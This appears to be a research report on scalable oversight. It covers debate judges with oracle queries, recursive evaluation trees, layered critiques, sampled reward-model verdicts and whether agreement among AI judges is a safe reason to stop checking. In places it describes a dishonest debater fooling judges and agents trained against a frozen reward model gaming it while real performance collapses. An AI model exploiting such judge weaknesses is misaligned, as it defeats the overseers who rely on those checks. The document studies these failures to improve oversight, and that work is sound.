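A judge can also check facts directly, which should be safer than relying on the debaters. In the proofs where a judge needs only a logarithmic number of bits, an opponent chooses the decisive point and the source of truth answers correctly. In 2026, a researcher tested what happens when a judge has to choose its own questions and some of the answers are wrong.

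The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of an imaginary state. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, read the description and argued for three rounds, one copy honestly and the other dishonestly. The judge could not read the description but could ask an oracle, another copy of the model, whether the text supported a claim. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The researcher tried two judges, one the same size as the debaters and one with 8 billion parameters, and varied how many questions they could ask the oracle.

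| Oracle queries allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each result for up to five queries comes from 318 debates. The dishonest debater fooled the larger judge 6 times with no queries and 28 times with one. Both judges did even worse with two queries. Five queries were better than two but worse than none.

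The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these mistakes. One was that the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle called it false. This happened in about 60 per cent of the larger judge's new mistakes. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that an official body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the body had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed", and the judge lost confidence in the honest side.

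About 80 per cent of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and when the oracle confirmed it, the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. An accurate oracle would not prevent this, because the error lies in what the judge asks and what it infers from the answer.

The experiment was small and used weak models by late-2026 standards. The result for 20 queries doesn't show that enough queries make the judge perfect, because it comes from only 39 debates, and a judge fooled 5 per cent of the time would have about a one in seven chance of getting all 39 right. The debates may also have been unusually easy. The larger judge knew nothing about the fictional worlds, yet picked the honest debater 98 per cent of the time without checking anything. In the published sample, the dishonest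 debater concedes the most damaging facts and tries to explain them away.

That high starting point left little for the queries to improve. Let e be the judge's error rate without checks, r the chance that checking corrects a wrong verdict, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. Checking reduces errors only if

e × r > (1 − e) × h.

The larger judge's error rate, e, was 1.9 per cent, so even if checking corrected every wrong verdict, it would help only if it spoiled fewer than 2 per cent of the right ones. In the experiment, allowing one query spoiled at least 22 of this judge's 312 right verdicts, or 7 per cent. The smaller judge's queries failed because it used them badly. It made far more mistakes without queries, so they could have spoiled up to 23 per cent of its right verdicts and still helped if they had corrected every wrong one.

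A similar problem appeared when Elasky and colleagues told judges to be more thorough. Their original prompt required the judge to work through an example, distrust the proposer's defence and find a specific failing case before rejecting a solution. They looked at a sample of debates in which the judge had accepted a solution after one critique but rejected it after the rebuttals, even though both debaters considered it correct. The judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes through an arithmetic mistake, and trusted it over both debaters' judgement.

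Removing these instructions, along with one to lean towards acceptance when in doubt, raised the 35B judge's score on solutions alone from 0.661 to 0.746. Its score with one critique hardly changed, and none of the 122B judge's scores changed by more than about 1.5 points. The researchers removed all the instructions together, so the demand for a worked example may not have been the main cause of the lower score. But telling a weak judge to check more was clearly a poor substitute for giving it a competent critic.

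People can misuse checks too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias* that participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A developer who saw only that a person had checked a wrong answer and felt sure of it would be falsely reassured.

A developer can test whether a few checks help by running the same judge on the same debates with and without checks, then reading the cases in which checking turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. If most of these errors come from false replies, the source of truth needs to be more accurate or to reply "unknown" more often. If the replies are true but the judge draws the wrong conclusion, the honest debater could choose the point to check and explain what each possible reply would mean for the verdict.

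## What longer reasoning and deeper recursion add to judges

A developer can also give the judge more compute by letting it reason for longer, sampling several verdicts from it, or splitting its task among assistants that each check one part. Splitting can use the most compute, because the assistants may need assistants of their own.

### Evaluation as a tree of calls

In recursive reward modelling, assistants help a person evaluate a harder task. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related method, iterated amplification, in which an expert splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still lists both methods among the proposals for training models on tasks that people find hard to supervise.

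If every call hands parts of its work to b smaller calls, down to a depth of d, the full tree contains

(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

calls. With three subquestions per call, a tree of depth 3 has 40 calls and a tree of depth 4 has 121. Suppose each call independently goes wrong 2 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one error somewhere is then 1 − 0.98^40, or 55 per cent, for the smaller tree and 91 per cent for the larger one.

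Some of these errors cause false alarms instead of missed flaws. Suppose the 40-call tree reviews a contract, and each call reports a flaw if it finds one or if a call below it reports one. Only four calls, from the one that reads a passage to the one at the top, have to handle a real flaw in that passage correctly, so the tree misses it about 8 per cent of the time. A false alarm can start at any of the 40 calls, so the tree would raise one on a sound contract 55 per cent of the time. A developer could tell each call to discard doubtful reports from below, but some of those reports would be correct.

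The calculation also leaves out anything that nobody thought to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of training an agent to write research papers, with assistants that check whether the experiments were sound and the writing clear. If the evaluation omits some aspect of the work, the agent may change it in whatever way raises its score. The paper proposes having one assistant suggest how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions, which adds calls.

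### When errors spread

Let e be the chance that a call makes a new error, and s the chance that an error in one of its inputs survives into its own answer. The average number of errors that reach the top of the tree is

e × (1 + bs + (bs)² + … + (bs)^d).

With e at 2 per cent and three subquestions per call, this gives:

| Share of errors caught at each level | Depth 3 (40 calls) | Depth 4 (121 calls) |
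|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 2.42 |
| Half | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Four fifths | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If each call relies on b others and misses a share s of their errors, errors keep accumulating with depth when bs is 1 or more and level off when it is less. For errors to level off, a call that relies on three others therefore has to catch more than two thirds of their errors, and a call that relies on ten has to catch more than nine tenths. Splitting a task into more pieces makes each piece easier, but the call that combines them has to catch a larger share of their errors.

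One of Christiano and colleagues' test tasks, finding the distance between two points in a network, shows how a check that takes little computation can catch some errors. The procedure queries a copy of the model for the first point after the start on the shortest route, then for that point's distance from the destination. If the suggested point isn't next to the start, it must be wrong, and the procedure returns "?" instead of a distance. The check doesn't catch a neighbouring point that leads to a longer route. To reduce such errors, the procedure compares two candidate points and keeps the one closer to the destination.

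*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calculates what checking every call in a 121-call tree would require. The calls at the bottom are right 55 per cent of the time, and each step that combines answers is right 90 per cent. Without checks, the chance of a correct result falls to 15 per cent after one level, 0.3 per cent after two and less than one in ten million after three.

Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the check's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that it accepts a right answer divided by the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In Aksu's example, each check accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so the ratio is 4. Seven independent checks on every call would bring the chance of any error in the whole tree below 1 per cent.

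Seven checks per call would total 847 only if every answer passed, because an answer that fails any check has to be replaced and checked again. A right answer passes all seven only 21 per cent of the time, so each place in the tree would need about 32 calls on average, and the whole tree about 3,900. Aksu's guarantee also requires the checks to make independent errors. If all seven use the same evidence and miss the same errors, the later ones add almost nothing.

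*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that an early mistake can also spread through one long chain of reasoning, so none of this is a reason to put the whole task into a single chain.

### Training instead of running the tree

Neither method runs the full tree for every question. In iterated amplification, the model learns to directly give the answer that the expert and several copies of the model would reach together. The improved model then answers subquestions in the next round. Each round splits a question only once.

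Suppose the model has to say where a card ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle 32 times. It can work out where the card is after 16 shuffles, then follow it through 16 more. Splitting all the way down to single shuffles would take 63 calls. Once the model has learned to answer questions about 16 shuffles in one step, it needs only two calls to answer for 32, plus the work of splitting and combining.

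Christiano and colleagues tested this on five such tasks, using a program in place of the human expert. Producing each training answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model and to a second model that imitated the expert. Because they reused each answer about ten times, amplification only roughly doubled the computation per question compared with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification also needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the expert of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

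Training saves compute by replacing the tree with a single call, but that call is then all the developer sees. The trained model may reach its answers by a completely different method, so an overseer can't look through the subanswers to find where a mistake began. The mistakes can remain. In the 2 per cent example, if nothing caught any errors and the model copied them faithfully, its error rate would be 8 per cent after one level of training, 23 per cent after two and 55 per cent after three.

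The actual losses in accuracy were much smaller on the shuffling task. The model was always somewhat less accurate than the group it imitated, and the group was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model was at the depth below. But a program split these questions perfectly and every one had a definite answer, so the experiment doesn't show how errors would build up when people divide a vague question, such as whether a transport plan is good.

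*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a way to recover some of the lost oversight. Whenever the training target changes, a person working with copies of the model inspects the model. The inspections make the trained model less of a black box, but the developer has to run the larger system again for each one.

Assistants also need a reliable training signal of their own. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a model to split tasks, solve the parts and evaluate the results using scoring guides it writes. Rewarding guides that spread the scores widely requires no correct answers, but it made performance worse in a tree of subtasks, because the spread mostly reflected how hard the subtasks were. The method that worked compared the scores with verified outcomes, which overseers often lack.

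### Critiques of critiques

Another kind of recursion keeps the question whole and adds layers of review. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. One person reads two answers to a question and writes a critique with their own answer. Another person reads both answers and two such critiques, then writes a second-level critique with their own answer. This takes five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the second-level critique), so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among five people who answer independently.

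Thirty-two graduates took part, with 64 questions per test. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Test | One answer | Vote of five | Second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 85.9 |

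In mathematics, accuracy was 24 points higher than with a single answer, but voting would have achieved nearly two thirds of that gain with the same effort. The advantage over voting ranged from 1.6 points, which is a single question, to 8.8 points. Adding a third level, which requires seven pieces of work, raised accuracy by another 6.3 points in English and 3.1 in mathematics.

The benefit was less clear when people reviewed work by an AI system that was better at the test than they were. On harder mathematics questions, people answering alone were right 43.8 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 68.8 per cent when they read two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, but those answers were right 63.3 per cent of the time, so most of the gain probably came from adopting them. Accuracy was 70.3 per cent with second-level critiques and 65.6 per cent with third-level critiques. Across two models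 and two tests, the third level did worse than the second in three of the four cases, though by only one to three questions.

AI critics gained even less. Wen and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly in one to six of ten attempts. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.7 per cent for a first answer to 34.6 after one critique, then to 35.2 and 35.9 at the next two levels. Separating the results by what the critic had read makes the reason clearer.

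| Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy (%) | First critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs right | 98.4 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Both inputs wrong | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The critic nearly always repeated an answer that both inputs shared, and did little better than chance when they differed, so adding more such levels cannot correct many mistakes. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, gave the right answer when both inputs were wrong 13.6 per cent of the time at the first level but only 2.7 per cent at the third. Both models are old, and newer critics may do better, but a developer can run the same test on any critic before adding a second layer.

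Layers of AI review also brought diminishing returns in practical use. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) covers 522 sessions with a system that writes code and draws charts. The first attempt failed in 392 of them. Specialised critics of code and charts recovered 344, and a final critic of the whole output recovered 7 of the remaining 48. Users rejected the other 41. If the final critic had matched the specialised critics' overall success rate, it would have recovered about 42 of the 48. The paper's formula for errors that escape every layer assumes that an error that gets past one critic is no more likely to get past the next. These figures give little support to that assumption, and they exclude any faulty work that users accepted.

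### Sampling more verdicts

A reward model scores answers so that training can reward the good ones. Older reward models produce just a number, whereas generative ones write out a judgement first, so a developer can sample several judgements and combine them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a generative one from a model with 27 billion parameters. It writes principles suited to the question, critiques each answer against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. The developer can use a second model to discard the half of the judgements that look least reliable, then adds up each answer's scores across the remaining samples.

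The table gives average accuracy at picking the best answer on four benchmarks.

| Judgements sampled | All scores added | Weaker half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Going from one judgement to eight added 2.7 points. Going from eight to 32 added only 0.4, or 0.8 with the second model. Part of the early gain comes from a weak starting point, because sampling requires some randomness, which makes a single judgement worse. With the randomness turned off, a single judgement from the same model scored 69.9, only 1.1 points below the score for 32 judgements. Adding the second model was a better use of compute than sampling more judgements, since eight judgements with it beat 32 without it.

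Averages across benchmarks hide where extra computation achieved little. On the benchmark of questions with checkable answers, 32 judgements raised accuracy from 59.8 to 60.4 per cent. The second model raised it to 63.2 per cent, but more than a third of the choices were still wrong.

Liu and colleagues also compared sampling with using a larger model. On Reward Bench, the easiest of the four benchmarks for their model, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model were together about as accurate as one from a 671-billion-parameter model. Sampling saves less compute than these sizes suggest, because the larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse on a sample of 300 questions than a 236-billion-parameter model trained for judging, so training helped more than long reasoning for this kind of general scoring.

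Shared errors probably explain much of the flattening. Aksu shows that if the errors of any two votes have a correlation of γ, then n votes are only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ at 0.1, eight votes are worth 4.7, 32 are worth 7.8, and no number is worth more than ten. Samples from one model reading one answer may well be more correlated than that.

Repeated reading is more useful when the judge lists faults instead of giving a verdict, because the developer can combine the faults found in every reading. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses this method to estimate the most a code reviewer could find, and cites an earlier result in which combining several reviews raised F1 by up to 44 per cent. False alarms also add up. If each reading finds a given flaw half the time and wrongly flags sound code 5 per cent of the time, five independent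 readings find 97 per cent of flaws but flag 23 per cent of sound code.

### More answers or more checking

When a model both solves problems and checks solutions, its developer has to divide the budget between the two. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the cost of S solutions with V written checks each as

S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In their main experiment a check was twice as long, so eight solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 520 solutions with none. The alternative to checking was to take the most common answer.

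Checking looked four times as efficient as voting when both used the same number of solutions, but voting did better on small and medium budgets when both used the same amount of compute. The next table gives the compute that checking required as a multiple of the compute voting needed to reach its best score.

| Model and test | To match voting | For the gain shown | Gain over voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
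| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 8× | 128× | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 64× | 512× | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, school mathematics | 4× | 64× | 1.7 |
| QwQ-32B, competition mathematics | 4× | 16× | 2.5 |

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so only checking could bring further gains. Checking helped most on difficult problems, where the right answer may be rare. On a harder competition test, it almost doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's score but used 256 times as much compute. The quality of the checks also mattered, as a model trained to verify needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

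Singhi and colleagues also found that as total compute C increased, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the compute budget, a developer should therefore produce about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often.

These results concern finding a good answer, but an overseer often has to accept or reject a single code change or proposed action, so it can't choose the most common of 128 answers. It could solve the task independently and compare, but only if it is capable enough and the task has one recognisable answer. The preference for voting therefore doesn't apply to most oversight. Counting the compute used for checks still matters, because a method that seems to use little compute per solution may use a lot once the developer includes them.

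Checking steps selectively can give higher accuracy than checking every step, even with a smaller budget. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compares ways of verifying the intermediate steps of mathematics solutions. Verifying every step took 64 calls and gave 45.0 per cent accuracy. Filtering the steps first took 58 calls and gave 47.6 per cent, and a fuller version of the method took 54 calls and gave 51.8 per cent.

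### Longer reasoning in small judges

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small judge models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, could tell whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions were correct. Thirteen of them were tested both with a limit of 10 tokens, which allowed only a verdict, and with a limit of 8,192, which let them reason first.

| Accuracy (%) | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
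|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6 | 87.2 |

Reasoning helped seven of the thirteen judges overall and hurt six, but the effect depended on the subject. Eight judges did better with quick verdicts on mathematics, and eight did better with reasoning on general questions. Qwen3 4B gained only 0.2 points overall, but its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.4 to 94.6 per cent. A developer who looked only at its overall score would have concluded that reasoning wasn't worth the money.

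The finding about mathematics is weak evidence for short checks, because the judges could see the correct answer. They mainly had to compare two numbers, and a long analysis gave them more chances to reject an obvious match. Verifiers that had to check each step of an Olympiad solution in *Hard2Verify* gained much more from longer reasoning. The prompts also differed, since the short one told judges to look only at the final answer. The results cover only two token limits, so they can't show where extra tokens stop helping.

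Accuracy is also a poor guide here because so many of the answers were right. One of the two models the judges assessed solved 95 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

Using juries of three judges made almost no difference, improving on the best single judge by 0.06 points. Reasoning did seem useful for scoring the overall quality of conversations, where there was no correct answer to match. Phi-4, the most accurate judge of right and wrong answers, came ninth on this task. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of much larger models. A version of it trained to reason came first, with 0.57. Much of the work people want to oversee resembles scoring conversations, although agreeing with a larger model doesn't prove good judgement.

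### When a model trains against the judge

A judge's rare mistakes become more common once a model is rewarded for passing. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are wrong but get the judge's highest score. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance of keeping one of these wrong answers is about 10 per cent with ten samples and 63 per cent with 100. If a judge that uses less compute gives its highest score to twice as many wrong answers, the chance with 100 samples rises to 87 per cent, even though the two judges would look almost identical in a test on ordinary answers.

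Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes highly scored behaviour more frequent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an example from Atari games, in which researchers trained a reward model, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent. The agent's reward-model score kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. People can close such loopholes by giving fresh feedback during training, so the budget for a judge has to include keeping it up to date.

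A small image game, rebuilt in 2026 from the 2018 pixel experiment, shows how much updating the judge can matter. An agent commits to a label for a picture and shows a weak judge four of its 36 squares. When the judge was trained only on random squares, the agent's labels became less accurate as it searched harder for persuasive squares. Adding an opponent who also chose squares prevented this. But when the judge was trained on squares that agents chose, the agent did about as well alone as in a debate, so retraining the judge could replace the opponent in this simple setting.

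Arcadia Alignment studied the same danger with language models in an experiment that selected among solutions, critiques and rebuttals. To imitate self-play, in which both sides improve against each other, it first gave more weight to the critiques that most damaged each solution, then favoured the solutions that survived them best. With ten draws from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite solution has an 18 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 2 per cent under random selection.

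The effect of selecting the judge's favourite solutions depended heavily on the task. When the judge saw only the solutions, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered it on the LiveCodeBench programming problems. Giving the solver more tokens for reasoning made its solutions better on average, but strong selection still lowered their accuracy in two of the three sets of questions.

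Selecting critiques as well had no clear benefit. This may be because an ordinary critic is enough, because ten draws put too little pressure on the solver for a stronger critic to matter, or because the estimates were too noisy to show a benefit. This kind of selection also can't reveal a trick that works on many questions, which a model might learn over a long training run.

The judge in this experiment cost about $3 per question, compared with $500 for the debaters, so a judge costing ten times as much would have raised the total by only about 5 per cent. Arcadia limited the judge to a single token because the method ranks solutions by the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. A judge that reasons first would give many solutions the same score unless the researchers sampled it many times. The experiment therefore varies the pressure on the judge but not the judge's own budget.

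In the training runs described earlier, Google DeepMind came closer to a direct comparison by training a solver against a judge that could reason and against one that barely could. But it changed the judge's private reasoning and answer length together, so the runs don't measure how much each extra token helps.

A developer could measure what longer reasoning adds to a judge by starting several training runs from the same model and questions, changing only the judge's token limit, and regularly testing the solver against a source of truth not used in training. The most useful result would be how long the judge's scores and the solver's real accuracy rise together in each run. A higher token limit may be worth the extra compute if it makes that period longer, even if the judge scores no better on a fixed test.

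## Whether agreement is a safe reason to stop

Developers who run several models or judges on the same question can save compute by stopping as soon as the outputs agree. They can detect agreement without knowing the right answer, and outputs that agree are usually right. But the models or judges may also agree because they make the same mistake, and then stopping early skips checks that the question needed.

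### How the stopping rules work

In basic majority voting, the developer collects a fixed number of answers, even if the early ones agree, and takes the most common. The answers can come from several models or from one model sampled repeatedly. *ConSol* (2025) reports that researchers often use 40 or 64 samples per question. On an easy question, nearly all the samples give the same answer.

Adaptive stopping counts the votes as they arrive. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) used this to cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains the rule, the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, and the leader's true share of the vote between them follows the distribution

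Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1).

Sampling stops once the probability that the leading answer's long-run share exceeds one half passes a threshold. At a 95 per cent threshold, four matching answers are enough, because they bring the probability to 96.9 per cent. If one of the first four answers differs and all later ones match the leader, sampling continues until the count is six to one.

Consensus stopping applies the same idea to multi-agent discussion, which then ends in the first round in which all the models agree.

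These rules estimate which answer the models will settle on, so a model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten will reach four matching votes as quickly as one that is right nine times in ten. Checking the count after every sample also raises the chance of stopping on a lead that arose by luck. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer methods that correct for this, but they still certify only that an answer is the most common or has an absolute majority. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from the models tested. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, a collection of graduate-level science questions, the answers were highly consistent 77 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent of those consistent answers were wrong.

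### Five judges who agree

Suppose five judges each give the right verdict on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all five are right on 32.8 per cent of the questions (0.8^5) and all wrong on 0.03 per cent (0.2^5). A unanimous verdict is therefore wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that all five make the same mistake on 10 per cent of the questions. To remain 80 per cent accurate, each judge must err on one ninth of the rest, and we can let those errors be independent. All five are then right on 0.9 × (8/9)^5, or 49.9 per cent, of the questions and wrong on just over 10 per cent, so a unanimous verdict is wrong

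10.0 / (49.9 + 10.0) = 17 per cent

of the time.

| Per cent | Independent errors | Shared mistake on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 94 | 89 |
| Questions with a unanimous verdict | 33 | 60 |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1 | 17 |

Majority-vote accuracy falls by only five percentage points, but unanimous verdicts become about 170 times as likely to be wrong. The judges also agree almost twice as often, so a developer who stops when the judges agree would save more compute with the worse panel.

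Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. Ten judges with the same weakness would still be unanimously wrong on 10 per cent of the questions, but they would be unanimously right less often than a smaller panel would, so 27 per cent of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

### How often models share mistakes

In the second panel, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The correlation in real panels is often at least as high.

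Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9 per cent of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 per cent. The panel's majority vote scored 0.2 points higher than its best member on this test, but 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. The correct label was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found about the same loss of independence on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

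*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares panels of older open models with panels of newer, more accurate ones. It also uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs about safety. The last column gives the number of independent judges whose votes would carry as much information as the panel's.

| Panel | Test | Average correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
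| Nine models, seven families | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, two prompts each | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 |

On RewardBench, the three newest models were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. One possible reason is that capable models fail only on the hardest questions, but the correlation on RewardBench hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the open models' results.

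Using judges from different companies helped little. The newer models' errors were about as correlated across providers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The errors of newer and older models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a mixed panel of eleven judges was worth 3.8 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three newest models on RewardBench (91.5 against 93.3 per cent) but more accurate on the safety pairs (71.3 against 68.0 per cent).

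Independence is only part of what makes a second judge useful. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When the verdicts were read from the models' internal activations in a second way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A developer may therefore gain more from a second judge that is more accurate than from one that differs more from the first.

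On the safety pairs, the newest models were wrong about 29 per cent of the time. By the same formula, with a correlation of 0.60, two such judges that agree would still be wrong about 25 per cent of the time, so a second judge's agreement adds very little assurance.

Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim too. The test detects these six shared errors but misses the other four, where both models accept only the false claim. A low count is therefore poor evidence of safety, particularly for models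 trained to be consistent.

### The case for a short discussion

Shared mistakes are a reason to distrust agreement, but they don't make long discussions worthwhile. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, 2026) had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini discuss questions from five benchmarks, each reading answers from two randomly chosen peers per round. Accuracy was close to its peak in rounds two to five. Three-round discussions averaged 77.3 per cent accuracy and used about 12,400 tokens per question, compared with 76.9 per cent and about 57,400 tokens for 14 rounds.

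Stopping at round three also took fewer tokens than two adaptive rules, with similar accuracy. The adaptive rules required two stable rounds in a row, so they could never stop before round three. But on GSM8K, the more capable GPT-4.1 did worse with the short limit, scoring 91.3 per cent after three rounds and 96.0 per cent after all 14.

Much of the apparent benefit of discussion may come from giving a model a second chance. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each with up to ten options. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered again, either after reconsidering alone or after reading the others' answers and reasoning.

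| | Accuracy of majority vote (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| First answers only | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Reading the others' reasoning | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Full discussion used 57 per cent more tokens than reconsidering alone and gave the same group accuracy, because it corrected 107 group answers and made 107 correct ones wrong. Individual copies became more accurate on disputed questions (45.9 against 42.2 per cent), but the vote did not. The result covers only one round among identical models, so it doesn't show whether different models could gain more from discussion.

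Theory gives some reason to think that agreement is a safe reason to stop. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) combines two earlier results. If each model's belief in the right answer already equals the average belief of the models whose responses it receives, a round of discussion leaves its expected belief unchanged. If at least one model has a response that clearly fits the truth better than any alternative, discussion can spread that response. Yoa and colleagues therefore let one model answer alone and consult others only when its confidence in the words of its answer is low. This method used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model.

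*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for stopping on agreement. Two different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, answer separately, and only disagreements go on to discussion and then to a wider vote. On MMLU, an older set of exam questions, the two models agreed on 80 per cent of questions and were right on 92 per cent of those. Making them discuss every question doubled token use and raised overall accuracy from 86.30 to 86.36 per cent.

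Stopping at agreement did little harm on average for these questions. But the 8 per cent of agreed answers that were wrong made up nearly half of the system's remaining mistakes. No later stage could correct them, as with other rules that recheck only doubtful cases.

### When discussion produces a wrong consensus

Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because by then the models have influenced each other. Hao and colleagues tested this influence by showing GPT-4o four peer answers that the researchers had selected. It was right 5.6 per cent of the time when none of the four was correct, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were.

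In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues measured how often a whole group of models agreed on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects and discussed them for up to three further rounds. Counting the models' first answers as round 1, consensus stopping ended the discussion at round 1.36 to 1.81 on average, depending on the subject. Among cases that stopped before the last round, accuracy ranged from 67.9 per cent in law to 94.9 per cent in mathematics.

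The three models disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions, and they eventually agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9 per cent. On the 2,195 questions where they agreed from the start, they ended with a shared wrong answer to 117, or about 5 per cent. Disputed questions are harder, so social pressure doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the two kinds of agreement alike, and a developer can easily record whether the models agreed before they saw each other's answers.

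Discussion made the group more accurate. In engineering, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 67.6 per cent on first answers to 77.9 per cent after one exchange and 80.0 per cent after three. But DeepSeek-R1 improved from 58.4 to 78.3 per cent just by reviewing its own work, which fits the finding that reconsidering answers accounts for much of the gain.

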